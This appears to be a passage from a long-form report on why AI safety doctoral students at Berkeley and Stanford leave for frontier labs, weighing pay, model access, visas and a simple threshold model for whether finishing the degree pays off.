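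If the labs' teams grew at a similar pace, a team that used to hire ten people a year, one of them from an unfinished doctorate, might now hire thirty. Even if its preferences had not changed, it would now take three such students a year, and advisers would see three times as many departures.

Whether each student has become more likely to leave depends on how much the number of students working on safety has grown. Total computer science enrolment grew by 25 percent between 2020 and 2025 in the 63 departments that the Computing Research Association follows. In this example, the chance of leaving rose if the number of safety students grew no faster than that, and stayed the same if it tripled along with the jobs. Total enrolment is a weak guide, and the number of safety students probably grew by well over 25 percent because the field attracts far more students than it used to, but neither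 university publishes enrolment by research interest.

Official completion figures will be slow to show any change. Stanford cannot calculate a six-year graduation rate for its autumn 2022 entrants before 2028, and the University of California cannot calculate its ten-year rate for that year's entrants before 2032. The most recent classes in the ten-year figures entered in 2013–15, so most of those students had finished or left before the period in question began.

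## What draws students out before they finish?

Most people who finish a doctorate in AI go to work for companies. The share was 70.7 percent in 2022, up from 40.9 percent in 2011, according to Stanford's AI Index, as cited in *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 爱范儿. A student who leaves two or three years before finishing could probably have gotten a similar job after graduating. Higher pay and better equipment are therefore reasons to leave early only if the student would lose something by waiting.

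Students who left have said little about why. Burns, Treutlein and Jenner do not appear to have published their reasons for leaving when they did. Burns explained in his interview why he had chosen his research problem, but he was still a student at the time. Ziegler came a little closer to giving a reason, since he thought many other people could get a lab job after a few weeks of preparation, as he had. But that view concerns whether the degree is necessary, and he left Stanford before 2022. Explanations therefore have to rely mostly on salaries, job advertisements and research on other people, many of them professors or graduates.

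### Pay

Berkeley usually pays its doctoral research assistants for half-time work, however many hours they spend on research. According to the University of California's *Table 22 Student Titles Graduate Student Researcher*, that comes to between $3,174 and $4,480 a month from October 2026, or $38,088 to $53,760 a year. The scale covers every department, so EECS students could be anywhere on it.

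Stanford pays doctoral students more than Berkeley does. Stanford's *2026-27 Minimum Assistantship Salary Table* (2026) lists a minimum of $14,615 a quarter for a half-time research assistant, or about $58,500 a year. The fellowship stipend in Stanford's *For Directors of Graduate Admissions* is nearly the same. In summer, according to Stanford University, an adviser may offer computer science students up to 90 percent of a full-time post, which would bring the year's pay to about $70,200.

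These stipends are good by national standards. The median fellowship at American computer science departments pays $34,000 for nine months, according to the Computing Research Association, while Stanford's minimum for the same period is about $43,800.

In June, a job board listed one safety job, advertised in Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), at $350,000 a year. Anthropic offered $315,000 to $340,000 in an earlier version of the advertisement. Both figures exclude equity. The median of 89 research engineer salaries advertised on the same job board is $300,000, so students do not seem to have to accept lower pay than other research engineers to work on safety.

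If a student two years from filing a dissertation could take a job paying $350,000 a year either now or after finishing, taking it now would bring in $700,000 over those two years.

| Student's pay | One year | Two years | Given up by staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley, lowest step | $38,088 | $76,000 | $624,000 |
| Berkeley, highest step | $53,760 | $108,000 | $592,000 |
| Stanford, minimum | $58,462 | $117,000 | $583,000 |
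| Stanford, minimum with a 90 percent summer | $70,154 | $140,000 | $560,000 |

The differences between the two universities hardly matter at this scale, but taxes do. For a single person in California, income and payroll taxes would take very roughly 40 percent of the salary and perhaps a tenth of the stipend, so the student would give up a little over $300,000 in after-tax income by staying.

Universities also provide more than wages, but most of the extra is tuition and fees that a student would not owe after leaving. The University of California's *ASE Compensation Fact Sheet* (2026) puts the total package at $102,943 for a research assistant at UC Irvine who comes from outside California and has dependants. Wages make up $52,212 of that, and tuition and fees almost $32,000. The rest is health insurance and child care, and lab employees get benefits too.

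Berkeley's pay will rise, but not by enough to change the comparison. UAW 4811's *Tentative Agreement Summary*, the union's account of its 2026 contract with the University of California, lists raises of 12 to 45 percent over four years for current research and teaching assistants. Even a 45 percent raise at the highest pay step would bring pay to about $78,000.

Equity is much harder to value, because the advertisements give no amounts. As an illustration, take a grant of shares worth $800,000 that the employee receives in equal parts over four years. Two years of it are worth $400,000, which raises the cost of staying at Stanford from $583,000 to $983,000. If the share price doubles soon after the student joins, the cost is about $1.4 million, and if the shares become worthless it is $583,000 again. Waiting also has a less obvious cost. If the price doubles while the student is finishing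 the dissertation, a later grant of $800,000 buys half as many shares. A student who expects the company to grow quickly thus has a reason to join early that has nothing to do with salary. (Equity also gives safety researchers a financial interest in the company whose models they test.)

Sums like these show that waiting is expensive, which probably influences some students. They don't explain as well why particular students leave. Every machine learning student at Berkeley faces much the same pay gap, and Kuba and Kapur appear to have stayed. Pay also can't explain why someone would choose a safety team, since the teams that build the models hire from the same departments.

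### What the employment records show

The best data on pay and moves to industry cover AI researchers in general. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, tracks about 42,000 of them in the United States from 2001 to 2021. It uses a large database of academic papers and counts people as AI researchers if they published most often in AI or a neighbouring field such as data science. It matches the names and affiliations on the papers to census records, which show each person's employer and earnings every quarter. Earlier studies mostly relied on publications, so they could not track people who moved to a company and stopped publishing.

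Any employer outside higher education counted as industry, including a non-profit such as METR.

Among top earners, the gap between industry and university researchers' pay grew from about $294,000 in 2001 to $1.5 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars. The threshold for the top 1 percent rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry, and from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities. These earnings include shares that employees had received and options they had exercised, but not options they still held, so the true gap is probably larger.

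Few doctoral students can expect to earn close to the top 1 percent soon after leaving. The gap between industry and universities is smaller lower down the pay scale, but still large. The threshold for the top 10 percent rose from $236,300 to $517,300 in industry, and from $183,500 to $185,700 in universities. Over 2011–21, men in the data earned an average of $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in universities, while women earned $113,000 and $77,000. A salary of $350,000 today is worth roughly $250,000 in 2015 dollars. Anthropic's advertised pay is therefore well above what the average AI researcher in industry earned in that decade, but far below the top 1 percent unless its shares do very well.

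In 2021, 6.6 percent of researchers under 40 left universities for industry, compared with 1.1 percent of those aged 40 or over. The rate for the younger group had been 3.1 percent at the start of the period.

That sixfold difference doesn't show that students are dropping out for better pay. Akcigit and colleagues count someone as a researcher from their first paper, so their sample includes many doctoral students, but they don't separate students who quit from those who graduate. Students have to leave when they graduate, while professors can stay in their jobs. If every student in a department took six years to finish and 60 percent then joined companies, a tenth of its students would move to industry each year without anyone dropping out. An exit rate of 6.6 percent for researchers under 40 is therefore compatible with hardly any early departures.

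The employment records also leave out some students, because certain stipends do not appear in them. They tend to understate what the remaining students receive.

About 70 percent of the researchers who moved were still in industry within five years of leaving. That is somewhat discouraging for a student who takes a job and plans to come back, but most of these researchers probably had no degree left to finish.

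Akcigit and colleagues also compared people who moved to industry with people of the same age, in the same field and year, who moved between universities. Three years later, those who had gone to industry earned 63 percent more relative to the others. They published 64 percent fewer papers, from a base of about two a year, and received over six times as many patents, from a base of only 0.06 a year. These comparisons required about four years of university employment before the move, so they would exclude Jenner and Treutlein even if the data ran late enough.

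The data stop just before the period when the three Berkeley students left. After 2017, young researchers moved more often to firms over 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees, while their moves to other firms stayed flat. OpenAI and Anthropic were too young to be in the first group, so they had little to do with the rise by 2021, which came mostly from moves to companies like Google.

### Models and computing power

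A doctoral student can send questions to a company's released model and measure the answers. They can also download an open-weight model, whose internal numbers the developer has published, and study it directly on whatever computers the university has. Plenty of safety research needs only this kind of access. While he was a student at Berkeley, Burns published work on detecting whether a model treats a statement as true, and Jenner's 2024 paper examined a chess-playing network.

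Students outside the labs cannot study the internals of the labs' most capable models. Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability* describes how the company's researchers found millions of "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable ideas, in Claude 3.0 Sonnet. They later traced how such features combine inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it plans ahead or reasons in several steps, and checked whether its written reasoning matched what it was computing. Anthropic sold both models to customers but did not make their weights public, so an outside student could try the same methods only on some other model.

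In other safety research too, a lab employee can compare versions of a model from different points in training, or change the training data and rerun part of the process to see whether a bad behaviour disappears. Employees can also test a model before its release, when a worrying result could still change the company's plans. At Google DeepMind, Jenner works on chain-of-thought monitoring, which depends on reading a model's written reasoning, and companies often show outsiders only a summary of that reasoning.

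For the OpenAI paper on weak supervision, Burns and his co-authors trained GPT-4, then the company's strongest model, on labels from a much weaker one. He could not have run that experiment at Berkeley, because OpenAI did not let outsiders retrain the base model in that way. The move let him study his old question on a system much closer to the ones he was worried about, but that may not be why he left.

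Lab employees also get better AI help than students do. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, an essay written with Bharat Chandar, Frazier (2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of human work for each day its median researcher works. According to Frazier, staff use models months ahead of anything available to the public. Students can use public models, so their disadvantage is smaller than it first looks, but it would still add up over the two or more years a dissertation takes.

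Professors have been more open than students about wanting these resources. According to a second-hand report by 爱范儿, Anca Dragan, who advised doctoral students at CHAI, wanted the data, computing power and budget that frontier safety research needs when she joined Google DeepMind. Dragan works on safety, so her reasons would apply almost unchanged to a doctoral student in the field. Joey Gonzalez, another Berkeley professor, cited resources to explain why colleagues on leave might not come back. *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, 张's Chinese summary of an article from *The Information*, quotes him as saying it would be hard to give up industry's resources and return to research with poorly equipped graduate students.

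Students may feel the lack of computing power more sharply than these professors did, since they have less influence over how a university spends its money. But they can choose topics that need less computing power, and many do. Access to unreleased models is probably a stronger reason to leave for students who study the most capable models than for those who develop methods on small ones, and finishing a doctorate does not provide that access.

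### Hiring without the degree

Students can take these jobs before finishing because labs don't insist on a doctorate. Anthropic requires "at least a Bachelor's degree in a related field or equivalent experience" for its alignment jobs, and almost every doctoral student at Berkeley or Stanford met that requirement on arrival. The company also tells applicants that they need no formal credentials. Experience writing research papers on machine learning or AI safety is an advantage, as is experience with large language models.

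The job of managing the interpretability team has the same degree requirement and is advertised at $340,000 to $425,000. But it also requires at least two to five years of experience managing technical staff, so few doctoral students could apply.

These are minimum requirements at one company, Anthropic, and they don't show whom it hires. A team could accept applications from people with bachelor's degrees and still give most of its jobs to people with doctorates. The three Berkeley cases are better evidence that students can be hired without finishing their degrees.

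Labs can also judge students by their published work. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, compared people whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar people whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top firm within one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. Since the two groups were otherwise alike, acceptance itself probably caused the increase, perhaps because companies notice accepted papers. The effect was stronger for men. Women who were students or postdocs became more likely to get a tenure-track post, which can lead to a permanent professorship.

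A doctoral student in machine learning may have several conference papers by the third year. If a company hires based on those papers, the student can get an offer long before finishing the dissertation, and the remaining years add less to the application than the first few did. However, Miserocchi and colleagues did not study dropping out, and many of the people they compared would have finished their degrees before they moved.

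Labs can also hire people whose work they already know, in which case the team leader would learn very little from a diploma. Treutlein had written a paper with Hubinger before he joined Hubinger's team, and residencies such as Hu's at Anthropic let a company watch someone work for months.

Noam Brown, a prominent OpenAI researcher who helped develop its o1 reasoning model, said on the podcast *Training Data* on 24 November 2026 that promising students should drop out of university and join the labs now. He called this his most controversial opinion, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI researcher suggests dropping out of university for AI*. Brown expects AI to keep advancing quickly over the next two years as models help to develop their successors. His argument rests on timelines, the estimates of how soon AI will be able to do most research itself. He accepted that shortages of computing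 power and the need for human experts in some tasks could slow progress.

Brown said that he had hired people who left university early and that they had performed exceptionally well. They were undergraduates who had not completed their final year, rather than doctoral students who had spent three years in an adviser's group. He knows how the people he hired turned out, but has less reason to know what happened to students who dropped out and didn't get a job at OpenAI. When the interviewer raised Brown's own doctorate from Carnegie Mellon, he answered that he had studied before the current boom.

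His advice came too late to influence Burns, Treutlein or Jenner, and he was not talking about safety teams in particular. But students will hear it from someone who hires, and that may sway them more than a job advertisement would.

### What holds students back

For international students, the most serious obstacle to leaving is often immigration status. An F-1 visa is for study, so a student who withdraws to take a job needs another legal basis for working. This is usually an employer-sponsored visa, and the main type for skilled workers is limited in number. People who complete a degree can normally work for a time on their student status, so earning a master's along the way may make it easier to leave without the doctorate. Rules change, and individual cases differ.

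Anthropic sponsors visas and retains an immigration lawyer, but warns that it can't successfully sponsor every role or every candidate, a risk that American students with the same offer don't face. Staying enrolled at Berkeley gives international students some protection, because the new union contract provides up to three weeks of paid leave to travel for visa renewals.

International students in Berkeley's 2000–02 engineering and computer science classes finished more often than American students, and immigration status may be one reason. Other possible reasons are that international students have often given up more to come and that Berkeley selects them differently.

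Visa rules seem to affect when foreign researchers go to industry more than whether they go. Akcigit and colleagues found that the share of AI researchers in industry who were born in the United States fell from 51 percent in 2001–10 to 45 percent in 2011–21, while the shares born in China and India grew. Many of these immigrants presumably finished a degree first.

Fellowships do less to keep students enrolled. A student who leaves loses the stipend, but at Stanford the stipend is $58,500 a year and a lab salary is about six times as large. Jenner and Treutlein each had two fellowships and left anyway. A fellowship can also make it easier to stay, since it gives the student more freedom to choose a topic.

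Loyalty to co-authors and advisers probably keeps some students for a few more months, particularly when a joint paper is nearly finished, but there is no good evidence on how often it changes the decision. Co-authors can finish a paper after one of them has moved, if the new employer allows it. A student who has promised to run the next year's experiments can't easily do that while working full-time. The student may also want the adviser's goodwill later, because returning to Berkeley requires a professor's written promise of support.

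Some people stay away from the labs because they distrust the companies or think the work is more useful elsewhere. Frazier and Chandar, at the University of Texas and Stanford, chose not to join a lab. They worry that AI expertise is concentrating inside a few companies and that society will lose the people it needs to govern what those companies build. Both already hold academic posts, so their choice was different from a student's.

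Some people in the AI safety community object more sharply, because they think that joining a frontier lab in any role helps it build dangerous systems sooner. Others reply that the companies will build these systems anyway and had better have alignment researchers when they do. A student who accepts the first view has a reason to refuse an offer at any salary, while one who accepts the second might feel some obligation to take it. After the resignations at OpenAI in 2024 and its closure of a safety team in 2026, an undecided student also has reason to consider that the team making the offer may not last as long as the doctorate would have. Students who turn down offers for these reasons rarely announce it, so nobody knows how many do.

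## Does a safety researcher gain by finishing the doctorate?

A student six months from filing should almost always finish. A student with three or more years left and a good offer from a safety team will probably do more useful research by leaving, unless they want to set research agendas or become a professor. Both claims are judgements, because nobody seems to have measured how much the last years of a doctorate improve a safety researcher's later work. Most published advice is about whether to start a doctorate, and several of the people giving it recommend the route they took themselves.

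### What a doctorate is supposed to teach

Adam Gleave did his doctorate at Berkeley and now runs FAR.AI, a research non-profit. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, by Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, sets out his case for the degree. He thinks AI safety is short of research leads, people who can come up with research ideas, pick the best ones and decide what to do when the results come in.

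Testing one idea can easily take six months, so someone working alone finds out about twice a year whether their judgement was good. An experienced mentor can often tell straight away that an idea is a dead end. Over two years, a doctoral student who brings the mentor an idea every week gets about a hundred verdicts, with reasons, compared with about four results from working alone. The student also has funding for several years and enough freedom to try two or more risky agendas. At a company, managers often choose the agenda, so employees get less practice with their own ideas.

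Gleave does not recommend the degree for most safety jobs. He thinks someone who mainly wants to build and run experiments will learn faster as an engineer on a good team.

*Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, a forum essay by someone who quit a doctorate in Germany, makes the opposite case. The writer thinks that most academic papers change nothing, often because the researchers picked a problem that no company needed solved. Company researchers hear about urgent problems as they come up and can put their solutions into use. The essay also describes doctoral students as poorly supervised and often unhappy. They may meet once a week with an adviser who may not know their topic well.

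The two essays disagree about how fast a student gets feedback, partly because they count different things as feedback. Gleave counts an adviser's opinion of an idea, which can come within days. The writer in Germany counts publication or adoption by a company, which can take years. An adviser's opinion is a good substitute for these only if the adviser is usually right. Gleave also admits that a doctorate teaches students to predict whether a project will work but teaches them very little about whether the result would matter for safety. Students at CHAI work around people who care about that, but most doctoral students elsewhere do not.

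### A threshold for finishing

A simple model shows where the two sides differ. It is only an illustration, and its inputs are guesses. Count a year of research at the lab as 1, and let

- *T* be the number of years left in which the person's research can still be useful,
- *n* the number of years needed to finish,
- *r* the student's yearly output as a share of what they would produce at the lab,
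- *g* the later gain from finishing, so that each year's work after the degree is worth 1 + *g*.

A student who leaves now produces *T*. One who finishes first and then takes the same job produces *rn* as a student and (1 + *g*)(*T* − *n*) afterwards. Finishing is better if

*rn* + (1 + *g*)(*T* − *n*) > *T*

which is the same as

*g* > *n*(1 − *r*) / (*T* − *n*).

The numerator is the research lost by staying, and the denominator is the number of useful years left after the doctorate. Suppose *r* is 0.6. A student who needs two more years loses 0.8 of a lab year. If 20 useful years remain, 18 of them come after the doctorate, so finishing is worthwhile if it makes the person's work in those years at least 4 percent more valuable. The table gives the same threshold for other cases. The 3.5-year column represents a Berkeley student two years into an eleven-semester programme.

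| Useful years left (*T*) | 3.5 years to finish | 2 years to finish | 6 months to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 4% | 1% |
| 10 | 22% | 10% | 2% |
| 5 | 93% | 27% | 4% |
| 3 | Never pays | 80% | 8% |

If a student does as much useful research at university as at the lab, *r* is 1 and the threshold is zero for any *T*, so even someone who expects very little time has no research reason to hurry.

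### How many useful years are left?

Jad Tarifi, who founded Google's first generative AI team and has a doctorate himself, said that AI "is going to be gone by the time you finish a Ph.D.", as Windows Central reported. He was talking about people who want to profit from the AI boom, and he meant that others will have solved the main problems by then. If that were also true of safety research, *T* would be smaller than *n*, and a researcher could gain by finishing only if *r* were at least 1.

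Gleave's case also depends on how soon transformative AI arrives. He estimates that becoming a research lead takes about five years, which makes the plan unattractive to anyone who expects transformative AI within that time. If it is ten years away, he thinks a researcher would still have about five years to use the skills.

A commenter on Gleave and colleagues objected that "within ten years" is not the same as "in ten years". Someone who believes the first has to allow for AI arriving next year. The model supports this objection. If a student has two years to go and *T* is equally likely to be anything from zero to ten years, the threshold is 22.5 percent, compared with 10 percent if the student is sure of having ten years.

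But uncertainty can also favour finishing. If a student thinks three useful years and twenty are equally likely, the threshold is about 8 percent, much closer to the figure for twenty years than to the 80 percent for three. The twenty-year case counts for more in the total because it has more working years.

Lawsen (2023), then a careers adviser, made a similar point in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*. He started from forecasts on the website Metaculus, which had a median date of July 2027 for artificial general intelligence. They implied a 45 percent chance that it would not have arrived by the end of a six-year doctorate, leaving out the chance that it already had when he wrote. Even if the six years produced nothing, the degree would be worth it if it made later work a little more than twice as valuable. Lawsen thought that such forecasts were too unreliable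 to take at face value and that a person's fit with a particular doctorate matters more.

Benjamin Todd replied to Lawsen that this treats a year of work as equally valuable whenever it happens. The safety field was growing fast, so a contribution to building it up would be worth perhaps 10 to 20 percent more for each year earlier it came. Researchers must also do some steps in order, so a hundred people cannot do in one year what ten can do in ten. If each year's research is worth 15 percent less than the previous year's, the threshold for a student with two years to go and twenty useful years left rises from 4 to 16 percent.

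Lawsen answered that some effects favor finishing the doctorate first. A student who does so skips their most junior years at the lab, which are probably their least productive. Research leads may also become more valuable as more newcomers need direction, and people will know more about advanced AI when it is closer. These points reduce Todd's correction, but I see no reason to expect them to cancel it, because a safety method developed after companies have deployed a system may be of little use.

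Someone who in March 2023 expected to have ten useful years left, and still expects them to end on the same date, now has a little over six. For a student with two years to go, the threshold has risen from 10 to about 19 percent. Timelines therefore matter more to a student deciding in 2026 than Lawsen's title suggests.

### How much do students produce before they finish?

The better argument in Lawsen's essay is about *r*. He compares a doctorate to an entry-level research job and thinks it is a mistake to count all of it as a delay to someone's career. One of his examples is a paper Burns wrote by his second year at Berkeley, on finding out what a language model represents as true.

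Burns later worked on the same problem at OpenAI, where he could run experiments on GPT-4. His case shows that *r* was well above zero for him as a student, but not that it was as high as 1.

A student's *r* also changes during the doctorate. Courses, examinations and teaching take up much of the first two years at Berkeley, so output is probably lowest then. A student who leaves after the second year gives up the part of the programme with the most time for research. This is a reason not to judge the remaining years by the first two.

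The forum essay argues for a low *r* because even a good paper has little value if nobody uses it. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, an essay about jobs at frontier labs, adds that short timelines leave less time for outside research to reach the people who build the models. Inside a lab, part of a manager's job is to persuade colleagues to use the team's results. The essay accepts that plenty of outside work still has a large impact. But if the argument is right, *r* falls as *T* does, so short timelines weaken the case for finishing in two ways. With five useful years, two of them spent finishing, lowering *r* from 0.6 to 0.3 raises the threshold from 27 to 47 percent.

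The student's research topic probably matters more than any general figure. In *Should You Apply for a PhD in AI (2025-26)?*, Bhalgat recommends a doctorate for problems that need long concentration but no huge training runs, such as theory, new benchmarks and some interpretability. For these problems, *r* may be close to 1. It would be much lower for a student who wants to know why a lab's newest unreleased model deceives its users, because the student can't get access to the model. Bhalgat also warns that a larger model might solve a four-year problem, or make it irrelevant, halfway through the degree.

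Many projects fall between these extremes. In the comments under the forum essay, its writer called computing power a "medium-sized deal". Academics can show that a method works on a small model, but then someone with a bigger budget has to like the result enough to try it on a large one. The writer had regularly dropped ideas for lack of computing power.

### How much do the last years add?

The hardest quantity to estimate is *g*. A commenter on Gleave's essay suggested that a doctorate might triple the quality of someone's research, which would make *g* = 2, far above every figure in the table. The best research is worth many times the average, so tripled quality could easily make up for working half as many years.

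But the commenter was comparing a whole doctorate with none. A student who leaves after three and a half years keeps what they learned in that time. If quality rises evenly from 1 to 3 over five and a half years, it is already about 2.3 when the student leaves, and finishing would raise it by a further 32 percent. People learn at labs too. If two years at a lab would teach half as much as the last two years of the doctorate, finishing leaves the person only about 14 percent ahead. That is enough to justify finishing with ten useful years, but not with five.

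Students may not improve evenly over a doctorate. Gleave advises them to spend the first year or two mostly on other people's ideas, then to work more independently, and only later to build an agenda of their own. If students develop in that order, they learn the skill he values most late in the programme. Jenner and Treutlein left within five semesters, before most students would have got that far. This is a stronger argument for staying than Gleave's more general one about mentors, since students can find mentors elsewhere.

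Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, learned to do research outside a doctorate, and his only degree is a bachelor's. In an interview that Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2025 for 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, he called it "completely false" that people need to finish a PhD. He sees the doctorate as a place to gain skills, and thinks a student who gets a better research job has already got what they came for. He had recently persuaded Josh Engels, an interpretability student at MIT, to leave a few years early and join his team.

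Nanda said he was "very biased" about Engels, and people who hire students stand to gain from this advice. But he also agreed with much of Gleave's case. He said the field still needs people who can start new agendas, and that a doctorate is often a better place to learn to do this because industry managers allow less freedom. He thinks a researcher's team or adviser usually matters more than whether they work in industry or at a university. In his experience, the most famous professors are often the worst supervisors because they have so little time.

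For a student with an offer, then, the useful comparison is between the adviser and the future team leader. Treutlein already knew Hubinger, but most students know their adviser far better than the person who wants to hire them. Nanda suggests privately asking people who already work for each of them how much time they get with that person and what they would change.

Gleave's comparison also depends on universities still having enough good mentors. He says professors in top departments are comparable to senior team leads at industry labs, but many of those professors have since gone to work at such labs. At least 80 current or former professors worked at four leading AI companies by July 2026, according to a rough count by *The Atlantic* that 爱范儿 cites. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford joined Meta's superintelligence lab that month, 张 reported. A student whose adviser has just left for a company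 would gain less from staying than Gleave suggests.

AI tools could make *g* larger or smaller. Nathan Lambert, who trains open models at the research institute Ai2, argues in Interconnects' *Thoughts on the job market in the age of LLMs* that coding agents make experienced people more valuable, because someone still has to decide what the agents should work on. He expects that every researcher will need to know how to run a lab. That would raise the value of the judgement Gleave wants students to learn, at least until AI is better at that too. But Gross and colleagues think students who let AI write their dissertations may be skipping part of the training. These students went into industry more often, though that could be because those who already planned to do so put less effort into the dissertation.

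The fact that many good researchers have doctorates is weak evidence about *g*. Gleave thinks most research leads at industry labs have one, though the forum essay points out that the heads of interpretability at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degree. Berkeley and Stanford admit people who already show promise in research, and many of them might have become research leads without finishing a doctorate. Gleave agreed in the comments that admissions may explain a lot of the difference.

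As his most concrete evidence, he says a doctorate trains students to compare a method with a simple baseline, repeat runs with different random starting points and report how uncertain the results are. He says safety researchers without this training often skip these steps. These ordinary techniques matter, but a student can learn them in two years.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out the chance that the lab job will be gone by graduation. Cho (2024), in *i sensed anxiety and frustration at NeurIPS'24*, described students finishing their doctorates, some of them his own, who found a job market very different from the one they had expected when they applied about five years earlier. For a student with two years to finish and ten useful years left, a one-in-five chance of losing the offer for good raises the threshold from 10 to 22 percent if the next-best job would be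 half as useful. The risk is smaller for a student with strong papers and a team leader willing to wait.

Leaving can also be hard to reverse. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, an essay from late 2024, recommends starting a doctorate partly because students can leave for something better, though it warns that leaving may upset the adviser. Lawsen agrees that leaving a doctorate is easier than getting into one. These are good reasons to start, and for someone already enrolled they favour staying a little longer, provided the job offer will wait.

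Nanda said that taking a year's leave is often quite easy. That is broadly true at Stanford, and anyone there who is unsure should probably try the job during a leave before deciding. At Berkeley, computer science students usually have to withdraw, so the decision is closer to final.

The formula also counts everything the student does at the lab as a gain, although the lab might have hired someone else who was nearly as good. The forum essay, despite its title, raises this point in favour of doctorates. Suppose the next-best applicant would do 80 percent as well. Taking the job then adds only a fifth of a year's research each year, or two years' worth over ten years. Finishing the doctorate first adds 2.8 years' worth, 1.2 from the doctorate and 1.6 from the job afterwards, even if *g* is zero. This argument is weaker if the team is short of good applicants and would otherwise leave the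 post empty. A student can ask the team leader whether that is so, although the leader may overstate how much the team needs the student.

Pay, which strongly favours leaving, is missing too, as is the student's happiness. Gleave, Nanda and the writer in Germany all say that doctorates make many people miserable, though Gleave enjoyed his. Before starting the doctorate, the writer in Germany had planned to review the choice later, and when the time came was unhappy, unproductive and no longer convinced that the work mattered. For someone in that position, *r* is already low and is unlikely to recover by itself.

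### Two years in, or six months from filing

For a student two years in, the decision depends heavily on guesses about *T* and *g*. With ten useful years left, finishing has to make their later work 22 percent better than it would have been had they joined a lab. That is plausible for someone who wants to start a research agenda and has an attentive adviser. It seems unlikely for someone happy to carry out a good team's agenda, since Gleave himself thinks a team is the better place to learn to do that. With five useful years left, the required improvement is 93 percent, and I doubt that an ordinary doctorate achieves it.

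Almost none of this matters for a student six months from filing. The threshold is 4 percent even if only five useful years remain. Writing up may produce little new research, but even if *r* drops to 0.2 for those months, the threshold is only 9 percent. The student probably won't learn much more by then, so most of the benefit is the degree itself. A lab that wants the student will usually wait six months, and if it won't, the student may be able to file while employed.

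In *Letter to a PhD student*, Bessis, a mathematician who gave up a permanent research post at 35, advised a student close to finishing to complete the degree. The student feared that AI would do all intellectual work within one to three years. Bessis argued that technical training changes how a person thinks, and that this will stay useful whatever tools come next. He was writing about a field he did not know well, and not about safety. But his conclusion holds for a student six months from filing even if the fear is largely justified, because the threshold is only 8 percent with three useful years left and 40 percent with one.

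### What the degree is still good for in 2026

The clearest reason to finish is that a doctorate is close to essential for a professorship. Lambert tells students who ask him whether to leave that they have "little reason" to stay if they do not want to be professors and have an offer to do modelling research at a frontier lab. He adds that the reason people stay is often pride in having done something hard, which he respects. The share of new AI doctorates who went into academia fell from 41.6 percent in 2011 to 20 percent in 2022, according to the AI Index figures that 爱范儿 cites. Second-year students may not yet know whether they will want to teach, but leaving mostly settles that choice.

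The degree itself counts for much less inside the labs. Nanda calls a paper a "portable credential", because good work impresses people wherever the author did it. A well-known university group makes busy people more likely to read the paper, but a student gets that benefit before graduating. For a senior post on his team, Lambert asks for a doctorate or a similar number of years working in technology. A student who leaves the doctorate but stays in the field would therefore meet the requirement at about the same time as a classmate who finishes. According to the forum essay, the degree may still help people advance in some organisations.

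Henry Hoffmann, who chairs computer science at the University of Chicago, seems relaxed about students leaving before they finish the doctorate. He told Fortune (2025) that there is "no reason to force them to keep going" when they can already get the job they want. One of his students, who had no professional experience, had just left for ByteDance with an offer in the high six figures.

Governments care more about credentials than start-ups do, according to the essay on applying to PhDs, because large organisations often can't judge technical ability directly. A doctorate also gives people more credibility in AI governance, according to the forum essay. That probably matters most for someone who has published little or whose best work is confidential. A doctorate is not a firm requirement, at least for well-known people. The Commerce Department chose Burns to direct CAISI although his website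 lists no degree. The degree may be worth more to someone who leaves for a lab but later wants to advise a legislature or move to a university.

For foreign students, the main benefit of a doctoral programme may be permission to stay in the country. A commenter on the PhD application essay called American higher education one of the easiest routes to long-term work authorisation for people who are junior or have an unusual work history. A master's earned along the way may provide much of this benefit. A student whose employer can't get them a visa may have to stay in the programme regardless of the formula's result.

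## What happens to an adviser's group when students leave?

When a doctoral student leaves in the third year, the adviser loses the papers that student would have written and someone who was about to start training others. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Jenner and Treutlein studied, seems to have had little visible damage from their departures. It still has doctoral students and postdocs to supervise its interns. A group suffers more if its students keep leaving at that stage, or if the professor leaves too.

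### Who trains whom

New doctoral students usually join a project that an older student already runs. They learn how the group's code works, which experiments have failed and how to turn results into a paper. By the third or fourth year they lead their own projects, and towards the end they can supervise others while finishing their degrees. The professor chooses broad directions, raises money and might see each student once a week. Students write down little of what they know about a project, so the group keeps that knowledge mainly if a newer student works on the project before the older one leaves.

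Many of the interns' entries on CHAI's list of people name a mentor. Gleave, a doctoral student there until 2023, supervised nine of the interns, and Emmons supervised eight. Daniel Filan, another of Russell's students, supervised four, including Neel Nanda, who now recruits doctoral students to Google DeepMind. Russell is named as a mentor in only one entry. Most of the interns' projects lead to a workshop paper with the intern as first author, according to *CHAI 2026 Internship Opportunities*.

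Jenner was one of Gleave's interns. After Jenner came back as a doctoral student, he and Emmons supervised another intern, Leon Lang. Lang was to extend a mathematical model, in which an AI system has to work out what a person wants while helping them, to situations where some information is hidden. Emmons later took on another intern, Andrew Garber, for a closely related problem in which the AI can see more than the person can. Work on the subject could have continued after Jenner left, because Emmons also knew it. But Emmons has since finished his doctorate and joined Google DeepMind too.

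Advisers also lose experienced students to graduation, but they can plan for it and ask a newer student to take over. A third-year student who leaves for a lab may give only a few weeks' notice.

Internships also bring in doctoral students. Jenner, Treutlein and two of the students who entered in 2024, Julian Yocum and Michelle Li, had been CHAI interns. A group with fewer people who can supervise interns will probably know fewer of its applicants well.

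### Leaving in the third year instead of the sixth

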